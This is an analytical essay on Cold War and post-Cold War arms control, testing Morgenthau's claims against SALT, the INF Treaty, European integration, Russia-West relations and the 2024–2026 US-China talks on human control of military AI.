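The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, about a year after the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them. Delegations alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for thirty months, while Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, settled many of the hardest questions privately in Washington. This was the confidential bargaining Morgenthau recommended, but it bypassed the American experts. In 1971 Kissinger told Dobrynin that he did not mind whether the limits covered submarine missiles, and the administration then spent a year getting them included.

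Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a protocol of 1974 reduced this to one site. Both governments agreed to leave their own people exposed because a side that could stop most of its enemy's missiles might think it could strike first and survive the reply. Its rival would then build more missiles to get through the defence.

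The second agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |

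Replacing old launchers did not change the totals. The Soviet Union could add 210 submarine launchers if it dismantled 210 old launchers, most of them on land, and the United States could make the same trade with 54 old missiles.

Nixon accepted 648 fewer launchers than Brezhnev because the agreement left out the weapons in which the United States was ahead. The United States had about 450 long-range bombers to the Soviet Union's 140, and it had begun fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union did not test such a missile until 1973.

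The agreement counted launchers, so each side could multiply its warheads without adding launchers. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of some 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 818 land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), which carried up to 5,800. American estimates of all strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose between 1972 and 1981 from about 5,700 to 9,000 for the United States and from about 2,500 to 7,000 for the Soviet Union. The combined total nearly doubled while the number of launchers hardly changed.

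MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker uses all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500, but if every missile has ten, 200 missiles can attack all 1,000 silos. Each side then has more reason to fire early in a crisis. Submarines at sea limited the danger because neither side could find them all, so the victim could still retaliate.

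The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment but demanded inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but wanted to keep testing, which it needed to do to catch up. Neither offer was likely to attract the other side. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of MIRVs when a ban was still possible. The American military had partly justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and it kept them after the ABM Treaty removed that reason.

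SALT I stopped the race to build more launchers and an expensive race to build missile defences, but it did not stop the race to build more warheads. Without the ABM Treaty, both sides would probably have built even more warheads.

### How satellites made verification possible

On 4 August 1960 The Harvard Crimson reported Morgenthau's answer to a question about inspection. He said that to want effective inspection systems was "to desire a utopia or not to want disarmament". On 19 August an American aircraft over the Pacific caught a capsule of film that a spy satellite had dropped by parachute. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 spy plane's flights over the previous four years. Soviet satellites were photographing the United States by 1962.

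Satellites worked well for verifying SALT because the negotiators chose to count launchers. A missile silo takes many months to dig and stays where it is, and a missile submarine is too large to hide while it is being fitted out. Analysts could count both from photographs without anyone entering the other country. They could not see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, which was one reason the 1972 agreement covered launchers rather than warheads.

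The agreements referred to satellites only as "national technical means of verification", because neither government wanted to discuss its spying in public. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately conceal its weapons. A joint commission handled complaints in private. Morgenthau had assumed that checking an agreement required foreign inspectors, and therefore more trust than the rivals had, but satellites let them verify limits with very little trust.

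### SALT II and the INF Treaty

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250. Each side could have at most 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, no more than 820 of them on land. Because neither side could see inside the other's nose cones, the negotiators agreed that once a government had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them.

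After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments broadly kept to its main limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. This is good evidence for the common interest Morgenthau had described, because neither side was legally bound and relations were at their worst in twenty years.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 both to deploy American missiles there and to offer talks. The Soviet delegation walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983 and returned to nuclear talks in 1985. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under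 the treaty and the United States 846.

Satellites could not reliably track missiles on lorries, so under the treaty inspectors visited bases and were stationed outside a missile factory in each country. Earlier Soviet leaders had treated this kind of inspection as licensed spying. Gorbachev accepted it because he wanted to spend less on weapons and had stopped believing that the West was planning an attack. Morgenthau was wrong to call effective inspection utopian, but in this case it did depend on the political change he thought had to come first.

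### Did limits follow settlement?

The dates of the treaties allow a rough test of Morgenthau's claim that limits on arms have to wait for a political settlement.

| Agreement | Main limit | Political settlement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline and Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests only underground | Nothing signed, though pressure on Berlin had eased |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear powers | Nothing signed; West Germany still disputed its eastern frontiers |
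| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ceilings on launchers and defences | Treaties on Germany and Berlin, but none on Vietnam or the Middle East |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 launchers and bombers each | Europe settled, rivalry in Africa growing |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles of medium range | Europe still divided, Soviet troops in Afghanistan |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Germany united, Eastern Europe free |
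| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Cold War over, though Russia had fought Georgia in 2008 |

Most Cold War arms agreements came before a general settlement, so the claim that such a settlement must come first is false if it covers every kind of limit. SALT I comes closest to fitting the claim. The talks began before West Germany's first treaty with Moscow, but Nixon and Brezhnev signed nine days after the West German parliament had approved the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw. Progress in each negotiation probably helped the other.

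The claim holds up much better for reductions. Before 1987 the superpowers agreed only to avoid certain tests, keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, or limit their own arsenals to near existing levels. The INF Treaty required them to destroy weapons, but these carried only about 4 per cent of their warheads. The large cuts came after the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. This sequence is roughly what one would expect from Morgenthau's distinction between disarmament and arms control.

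### Negotiation, deterrence or luck

Arms control could have met its own goals and still have done little to prevent nuclear war. Deterrence is the simplest alternative explanation for why no such war occurred. Each government held back because it knew the other could destroy it in return. Deterrence worked before any arms control treaty existed, and it helps explain why the United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising and why the two powers stopped short of fighting over Berlin.

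Deterrence had to be maintained, however. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), which appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned the common assumption that a general nuclear war was extremely unlikely. He pointed out that a surprise attack might destroy bombers on the ground, so a country needed forces that could survive one. Governments met this need mostly on their own, by building silos and submarines. The ABM Treaty helped by ensuring that the surviving missiles would get through, so negotiation and deterrence are only partly rival explanations.

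Morgenthau did not trust deterrence to last. In *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* (1964), he wrote that the superpowers' fear of having to use force paralysed their commitment to use it. In a 1961 passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018), he had warned against the "thoughtless optimism" of assuming that a nuclear war cannot happen because it would be absurd.

The false alarms of the following decades gave him good reason. On 9 November 1979 a training programme running on a live computer made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack, and fighters took off before officers established that other sensors had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer near Moscow, told his superiors that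 it was a false alarm, reasoning that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket engines.

Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A 1990 report by the American president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". Some historians who have used East European records doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Petrov's case is also less clear than the popular story, because the decision to launch was not his and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion.

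Even so, these cases suggest that luck played some part. We cannot tell how large a part from forty years without a nuclear war, because that record could easily have occurred whether the danger was low or fairly high. If the chance of war was one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding it for forty years was 96 per cent. At one in a hundred it was still 67 per cent, and at three in a hundred about 30 per cent.

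Sceptics of negotiation are right that no arms treaty stopped the false alarms. Limits on launchers do not make warning satellites more reliable, and by 1983 negotiation between the superpowers had almost broken down. But political relations probably affected how officers and leaders interpreted an alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Within minutes the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia. Yeltsin was on good terms with Washington and had little reason to expect an attack. In the autumn of 1983 the same warning would have reached Yuri Andropov, a sick Soviet leader who had ordered his spies to look for signs of an attack.

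Deterrence best explains why neither superpower chose nuclear war, and luck helps explain why they did not stumble into one. Negotiation mattered less than either. It helped mainly by giving leaders a way to explain themselves, as Johnson did in 1967, and by lowering tension, which made them less dependent on luck.

### After New START

The limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons have since ended, as the political settlement did. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and President Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspections under New START, the last agreement, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Putin suspended Russia's participation in February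 2023 on the grounds that Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but said he would respect the treaty's limits. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. The day after the limits lapsed, the Kremlin said that negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need for early talks. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was asked about reports of an informal understanding to observe the limits for six months and replied that "it's hard to imagine any informal extension", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). An informal extension did have a precedent. When the SALT I limits on launchers expired in 1977, the American and Soviet governments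 each announced that they would go on observing them.

The talks did not start. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Peskov said in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

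On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the three leaders' statement set out no steps towards limits. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested that a commitment by the three leaders, with clear directives to start expert talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but their statement did not include such directives.

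The recent breakdowns support Morgenthau's older claim. Washington ended its regular talks with Moscow on strategic stability after the invasion of Ukraine. American and Chinese officials last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because the United States was sending weapons to Taiwan. In both cases, a territorial dispute ended the nuclear talks. Cameron concludes that governments should make arms control part of a wider strategy of political accommodation, and on this evidence he is right.

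China's smaller arsenal is a separate obstacle. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China has long said that the other two must make deep cuts before it will accept limits. Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks at Shenzhen, but Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

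The Soviet Union was once in a similar position. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, which would have kept it behind. It agreed to talks only once it had nearly as many long-range missiles as the United States. If China follows the same course, limits will come only after it has built many more weapons, unless Washington and Moscow are willing to cut theirs first.

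## Does accommodation lead to a world community?

Morgenthau hoped that diplomacy would let a world community grow, and that this community could one day support a world state. But the settlements he had in mind were bargains among governments, and negotiators can settle a frontier or limit missiles without changing how anyone feels about foreigners. A community consists of loyalties and habits among people, and he wrote little about how the bargains would produce them.

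### The missing step

The last page of *Politics Among Nations* refers to "the peace-preserving and community-building processes of diplomacy". The chapters before it explain at length how diplomacy preserves peace, but not how it builds community, which readers have to piece together from what Morgenthau wrote about nations and about the specialised agencies of the United Nations.

He thought that a nation holds together partly because people who oppose each other on one issue may be allies on another. Two people who disagree about wages may attend the same church or vote for the same party, so neither can treat the other as an enemy in everything. The blocs of 1948, by contrast, were on opposite sides of nearly every quarrel.

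According to a study guide by SuperSummary, he expected an international community to develop "from the satisfaction of common needs shared by members of different nations". He did not think the UN agencies that met such needs could outweigh the conflicts between national interests. Together these passages suggest the following process:

1. Governments settle or limit the disputes most likely to cause a war.
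2. With less to fear, they let joint agencies look after needs that their peoples share.
3. People come to depend on the agencies and to value them.
4. Some of their loyalty moves from the nation to a wider community.

Diplomacy brings about only the first stage, and after that it only prevents an obstacle. Accommodation is therefore at best a necessary condition for a world community. A government could follow all nine of Morgenthau's rules and leave its citizens as attached to their nation as before.

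His own account of human psychology makes the last stage hard to believe. As Lebow describes it, law and morality restrain people's egotism at home, so they transfer it to the nation and enjoy the nation's power vicariously. Behavior that would look ignoble in an individual then passes for patriotism. If this is right, the nation gives people a satisfaction that an agency for river traffic cannot. A community of all humanity could not provide it either, because it would have no outsiders to dominate.

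### Mitrany's joint agencies

The best-known account of how such agencies might bring peace is *A Working Peace System*, a 1943 pamphlet by David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who settled in Britain. In *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, Rosenboim (2013) places him among the many writers who outlined a new world order in response to the Second World War. The Foreign Office recruited him in 1939 to a group of experts who would think about the peace. According to Marius Lazurca's preface to the Romanian edition, *Un sistem de pace operativ* (Mitrany, 2023), Mitrany resigned in 1942, partly because many of his colleagues were adjusting their opinions to suit the ministry.

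Mitrany wanted governments to pool their control over particular needs, such as shipping, raw materials or communications. Each need would have its own agency, with authority over that need alone. Membership would be voluntary, and an agency's form could change with its work. The wartime allies had already pooled transport and materials in this way. He also cited the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that managed a river system across seven states without any change to the constitution.

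He opposed federations because a union of some states would be a larger state that competed with the rest. In a 1965 essay, he raised the same objection to a closed European union.

Mitrany also reversed Morgenthau's order, in which cooperation follows a political settlement. He expected a dense enough web of cooperation to bring peace indirectly. In a memorandum of June 1940 he proposed that the warring countries skip a formal peace settlement, which he thought the upheaval at the end of the war would make impossible, and go straight from the armistice to joint projects. He expected these projects to help reconcile the countries and give the new governments of the defeated ones some standing.

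Morgenthau nevertheless became one of Mitrany's most prominent supporters. In 1965 he lent his own copy of Mitrany's pamphlet to Kurt Dreifuss, an American campaigner for international cooperation who could not find one. Dreifuss then arranged a new edition, published in 1966 with an introduction by Morgenthau. In it he described the return of the old nationalism, the rise of a new one in the former colonies, and the "universalist" nationalism of the two superpowers. He concluded that only cooperation through international agencies could overcome nationalism, and that the future of civilisation depended on it.

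This was a marked change of emphasis from 1948, when Morgenthau had thought that such agencies could achieve little before a settlement. The two positions are compatible only if the danger of war had since receded. He did believe by then that the superpowers had decided to avoid direct confrontation, so he could say without contradiction that the time for joint agencies had come.

The campaign against smallpox is a fair test of Mitrany's idea. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and gave the World Health Organization more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from 1966. On 9 December 1979 a commission of scientists certified that the disease was gone. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan less than three weeks later, and the agency's success did not soften the quarrel that followed. The superpowers could cooperate closely on a shared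 need while remaining rivals.

### Was the world state only speculation?

Speer thought the theory broke down at the step from settlement to community. He compared Morgenthau's starting point with that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who thought that people without a government live in a constant state of war. Morgenthau's remedy reminded him more of John Locke, who thought people could keep many promises without a government and would set one up to fix the inconveniences of living without it. Speer argued that if states are driven by a lust for power, diplomats cannot lead them by small steps into a moral community. He traced the confusion to German romantic ideas of a nation as an organism that grows, though he conceded that readers might call his account of Morgenthau's sources "mere speculation".

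Rösch (2011), in *Hans J. Morgenthau, the “marginal man” in International Relations*, gives the best reply. He finds two concepts of power in Morgenthau's work, the drive to dominate and people's ability to shape their common life by acting together. Speer's premise leaves out the second. Rösch's reading makes the theory consistent, since the same people can both dominate and cooperate, but it does not predict when they will do one or the other.

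Speer also thought that Morgenthau misunderstood federalism. Citizens of a federation can be loyal to both their state and the union, so people would not have to stop being French or Russian before a limited world government could work. Speer doubted that John Stuart Mill would have accepted Morgenthau's use of his test, since the test did not require people to already form a complete society.

Governments have often helped to create the community that supports them. In the 1860s about a quarter of the French population lived in places where people did not speak French, according to Eugen Weber's history *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976). Schools, roads and military service made most of them French by 1914. This is good evidence against Morgenthau's claim that a community must come first. It supports Speer less, because the French state already controlled the territory and had the soldiers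 to keep it. Speer cited the American Civil War as a case in which government force united a divided people. The war killed more than 600,000 people, and nobody could recommend the method to countries with nuclear weapons.

The historian Campbell Craig argued that Morgenthau went back and forth between describing a world state as out of reach and prescribing one as the only escape from nuclear war. Craig thought the chance of success was so low that the world state in *Politics Among Nations* was "effectively speculation".

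Craig is right about the textbook, where the world state has so little influence on the advice to diplomats that Morgenthau could have left it out and kept all nine rules. His support for Mitrany partly answers Craig, because by 1966 he was recommending a practical method of building a world community as well as wishing for one. But he did not estimate how long the method would take or say how a government could tell whether it was working.

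Scheuerman (2010), in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, takes the goal more seriously. He writes that most realists today dismiss far-reaching reform as irresponsible utopianism, but that mid-century realists supported it and had an impressive model for achieving it. *The Realist Case for Global Reform* (2013), a review of his later book of the same name, reports his view that textbooks misrepresent Carr, Morgenthau and Niebuhr as defenders of the sovereign state who leave no place for morality. This corrects the popular picture of Morgenthau and suggests why he wanted the slow route, since a community that grew from shared needs would not require a conqueror. Western Europe offers more evidence than any other region on whether that route can work.

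### Coal, steel and the Saar

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a joint authority. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

The Schuman Plan was also a bargain between France and West Germany. The Allies still controlled the industry of the Ruhr, Germany's main source of coal and steel, and France feared what would happen when the controls ended. Under the plan, France kept a say over the Ruhr and access to its coal, while West Germany escaped the controls and became an equal partner. Schuman settled a dispute over vital interests by creating a joint agency, so accommodation and community-building happened in the same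 step.

The Saar, a coal-mining region that France had separated from the rest of Germany after the war, shows that a shared agency can even be set up before a dispute is settled. France and West Germany could not agree on the region's future when they signed the coal and steel treaty in 1951. In October 1955 two-thirds of the region's voters rejected a plan to make it a European territory, and France accepted the result. The Saar joined West Germany on 1 January 1957. Membership of the Community probably made the loss easier for France, because French industry kept its access to the region's coal.

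Mitrany's sequence therefore worked in the Saar, but Morgenthau's fits Franco-German relations as a whole. West Germany was divided, occupied and dependent on American protection, so France had less to fear from it than at any time since 1871. Belonging to the same alliance would not have been enough. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952, but they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and over two uninhabited islets in 1996.

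Integration went much more slowly where governments thought vital interests were at stake. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from the Community's Council for seven months, partly to stop majority voting. The six governments ended the dispute in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, agreeing to keep talking when a member considered its very important interests at stake. France insisted that the talks had to continue until everyone agreed. The arrangement resembled Morgenthau's fourth rule, that nations must be willing to compromise on all issues that are not vital to them.

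Haas, an American political scientist, expected more. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he argued that integration in one industry would create pressure for integration in others, and that business and labour leaders would shift their expectations and loyalties to the new centre. Common policies did spread from coal to trade, farming and eventually money, but loyalties shifted much less. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, most people who feel European at all put their nationality first, and only one or two in a hundred call themselves European only.

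After more than seventy years of European integration, the European Union has a parliament, a court and a currency that most of its members share, but each member keeps its own army. European integration is the most successful case of the process that Morgenthau and Mitrany hoped for, and it has produced a durable peace without a common state.

### Security communities

Karl Deutsch called this result a security community. Like Morgenthau, he was a refugee from central Europe, but Lebow counts him among those whose experiences strengthened their faith in reason and science. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), he and seven colleagues defined such a community as a group of people with dependable expectations that they will settle their disputes peacefully. They distinguished communities that had merged under one government, such as the United States, from those whose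 members stayed independent, such as the United States and Canada.

A study of ten historical cases found that communities of independent states were easier to create and keep than mergers. These communities needed only compatible political values, governments that could respond to one another's needs without violence, and the ability to predict one another's behaviour. Mergers required much more, and several had ended in civil war or secession. When a union breaks down, people fight over who controls the common government.

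Norway and Sweden had shared a king since 1814. When Norway's parliament ended the union in June 1905, both countries mobilised troops. That September their negotiators agreed that Norway would dismantle most of its new border forts and that both sides would keep a neutral zone along the frontier. Relations were better after the separation than they had been under the union. The two countries have never come near war since, and they later opened their borders and labour markets to each other's citizens.

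Britain and the United States show more clearly how accommodation can begin the process. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration and hinted at war if it refused, and Britain gave way. In 1901 it agreed that the United States alone could build and control a canal across Central America, and within five years it had withdrawn most of its forces from the region and from Canada, in effect accepting an American sphere of influence.

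Charles Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), treats this as a typical sequence. One power makes a concession to show that its intentions are limited, the other answers with restraint, contacts between the two societies grow, and finally their leaders and writers begin to describe the two countries as friends. He concludes that political reconciliation usually comes before trade and matters more. This is the best evidence for Morgenthau's missing step. But Britain and the United States already shared a language and much of their law, and Britain was worried about Germany. Kupchan also finds that similar social orders and cultures help rivals become friends. The cases show that accommodation can awaken a sense of community between similar peoples, but they are weak evidence that it can do so between dissimilar ones.

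They also cast doubt on Morgenthau's first premise, that sovereign states must eventually fight. Within a pair or group of states, the danger of war can fall so low that no member plans for it. His premise still stands for rivals such as Washington and Moscow, which have never reached this point.

### Do spheres of influence get in the way?

Morgenthau's short-term programme is in tension with his long-term one. Spheres of influence keep rivals apart, while a community needs trade, travel, common work and marriages across the boundaries between those spheres. Declaring that crossing such a boundary means war also works against Mitrany's aim of making frontiers matter less.

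Britain and the United States had little difficulty forming a community because people and goods moved freely between their spheres. In Europe, however, the Soviet sphere depended on keeping people in, and its governments restricted travel, letters and foreign newspapers. Community did grow during the Cold War, but only inside the Western sphere, and fear of the Soviet Union did much to encourage it.

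Willy Brandt's eastern policy offered a way to join the two parts of the programme by accepting the dividing line in order to make it easier to cross. Egon Bahr had summed up the approach in 1963 as "change through rapprochement". Telephone calls between the two halves of Berlin, which East Germany had cut off in 1952, resumed in January 1971 on ten lines. By the late 1980s West Germans were making tens of millions of calls a year to the East, and more than a million East Germans below retirement age visited the West in 1987. This is the clearest case of accepting a sphere of influence as a step towards a common life, though here too the people on either side already thought of themselves as one nation.

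The East German government allowed these contacts largely because it needed West German money, and it had good reason to fear them. It lasted less than a year after opening the border in November 1989. When a government cannot survive free contact with its neighbours, a growing community threatens its institutions, and so a vital interest in Morgenthau's sense. Such a rival may accept accommodation, but it will resist the growth of a community.

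The networks that formed around the Helsinki Final Act faced the same resistance. The Act was an accommodation among governments, and private citizens used its humanitarian promises to work together across borders. Millicent Fenwick, an American congresswoman, met the physicist Yuri Orlov in Moscow in 1975 and persuaded Congress to set up a commission to monitor the Act. In 1978 Americans in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, to support people monitoring the Act abroad. The same year, Polish dissidents and members of Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 met secretly in the mountains on their common border.

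Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) describes a "boomerang pattern" in which people whose own government will not listen appeal to allies in another country, who get their government to put pressure on the first. These networks had the moral standards that Morgenthau said the world lacked, which people shared across nations and made sacrifices for. But the networks were small. Charter 77 gathered fewer than 2,000 signatures in Czechoslovakia, a country of fifteen million. Its members agreed on rights against governments but did not give their loyalty to a common government. In January 2023, a Moscow court ordered the closure of Yuri Orlov's Moscow Helsinki Group, which activists had revived in 1989.

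### Russia and the West after 1991

Russia's relations with the West after 1991 are the fullest test of whether accommodation leads to community between former rivals. Soviet troops had gone home or were leaving, the two sides had greatly reduced their nuclear weapons, and the ideological quarrel was over. In the Founding Act of May 1997, NATO and Russia declared that they did not consider each other adversaries.

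Joint institutions followed, much as Morgenthau and Mitrany would have wanted. In 1996 Russia joined the Council of Europe, which protects human rights, and its citizens could then take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. By the end of 2021 about a quarter of the cases waiting there came from Russia. Russia belonged to the Group of Eight from the late 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2012. It supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. Russian and American astronauts had lived together on the International Space Station since 2000.

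None of this stopped Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 or invading the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. The other seven members of the Group of Eight excluded it after Crimea, and the Council of Europe expelled it three weeks after the invasion. In his preface to Mitrany, Lazurca calls the war a crisis for the project of uniting the continent "from Lisbon to Vladivostok". The crews on the space station went on working together, but this helped diplomats no more than the smallpox campaign had.

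Public opinion followed the governments' disputes more than their shared institutions. In January 2015 the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, found that more than 80 per cent of Russians had a negative view of the United States, the highest figure since it began asking in 1988. State television was partly responsible, which suggests that a government can easily undo whatever common feeling its citizens have developed with other peoples.

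One explanation is that NATO and Russia built joint agencies before settling their quarrel, which Morgenthau had warned in 1948 would not work. NATO took in fourteen countries between 1999 and 2020, most of them from the former Soviet sphere, and promised in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, while Russia objected more and more strongly. George Kennan warned in 1997 that enlargement would be a "fateful error" that would inflame Russian nationalism.

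This explanation is hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier settlement with Ukraine itself. In a 1997 treaty Russia recognised Ukraine's borders, which included Crimea, and a separate agreement let the Russian navy stay in Sevastopol. This was the kind of accommodation Morgenthau recommended, with a real concession to each side, but Russia broke it in 2014. In a July 2021 essay, President Putin wrote that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. These claims went beyond an objection to NATO.

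Both explanations probably contain some truth, and we cannot know whether a firmer settlement over NATO would have held. Either way, the thirty years after 1991 give little support to the idea that accommodation starts a process that continues by itself. The agencies depended on good political relations but were too weak to maintain them. In Western Europe, the American alliance and similar systems of government maintained good relations.

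### Bull's society of states

The step from accommodation to a world community may be unnecessary. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states can form a society without a government over them. They do so when they recognise some common interests, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and take part in common institutions. He counted the balance of power, international law, the great powers, war and diplomacy among these institutions.

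Bull rejected the comparison between states without a world government and individuals without a state. A person can be killed in his sleep, so nobody is safe without protection. States are harder to destroy and very unequal in power, and they have usually been able to keep some order among themselves. They all have an interest in limiting violence and keeping promises. Diplomacy serves this society of states by carrying messages, reducing friction and showing that governments accept one another's existence. On this account, negotiation is justified even if it does not lead to a world state.

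Bull's argument explains much of the record better than Morgenthau's, including the hotline and the settlement over Cuba. It also fits small countries' complaints, because Bull recognised that order among the great powers often comes at the expense of justice. He distinguished between accepting that a rival controls a region and accepting that it has a right to. The West accepted Soviet control of Hungary only as a fact.

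Morgenthau called diplomacy the best means of preserving peace that sovereign nations have, but "not good enough" in the nuclear age. Whether he or Bull is right depends on whether the danger of war stays the same. If the chance of a nuclear war is one in a hundred every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 37 per cent, and for five centuries it is less than 1 per cent. In that case Morgenthau is right, and a society of states only postpones disaster. If the chance instead starts at one in a hundred and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 82 per cent. Bull's position requires the danger to keep falling, and security communities show that it can, at least among friendly states. A world state would have its own dangers, since a civil war inside it could also be nuclear.

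Bull's account still requires some community. He thought that the old European society of states had rested on a common culture, and that its rules had weakened as it spread across the world. He expected its future to depend partly on a wider culture of shared ideas and values, at first among diplomats and political leaders. Bargaining alone cannot create such a culture, but at first the culture would need to include only a few thousand officials rather than all of humanity.

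## What have the United States and China negotiated over advanced AI?

Hedley Bull's society of states needs little more than a few common rules and officials who keep talking to each other. The United States and China have roughly that much on advanced AI, the most capable systems of the day. Since May 2024 they have set up a dialogue, promised to create a channel for reporting incidents, and made two pledges about human control of weapons. Almost all of this is recorded only in the two governments' separate statements, which do not always match.

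| Date | Occasion | What they agreed on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate summaries |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence in separate summaries |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | To start a dialogue between the governments | Chinese announcement and remarks by the US Treasury secretary |
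| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | The next round of the dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists of outcomes |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans will take part in military decisions | Remarks by the US Treasury secretary |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss safety, and in their summary they raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China. According to the Chinese summary, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, chiefly the controls on advanced chips that Washington had imposed in October 2022. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while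 Biden was president.

Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, according to both governments, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, but China had not. The pledge required little change from either government, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither can check that the other is keeping it, because satellites can count missile silos but can't see the software in a command centre. The pledge also doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack, so a president may still decide to launch because of a false alarm from an AI system.

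Lima remains the only occasion on which the two governments published the same words about AI and weapons.

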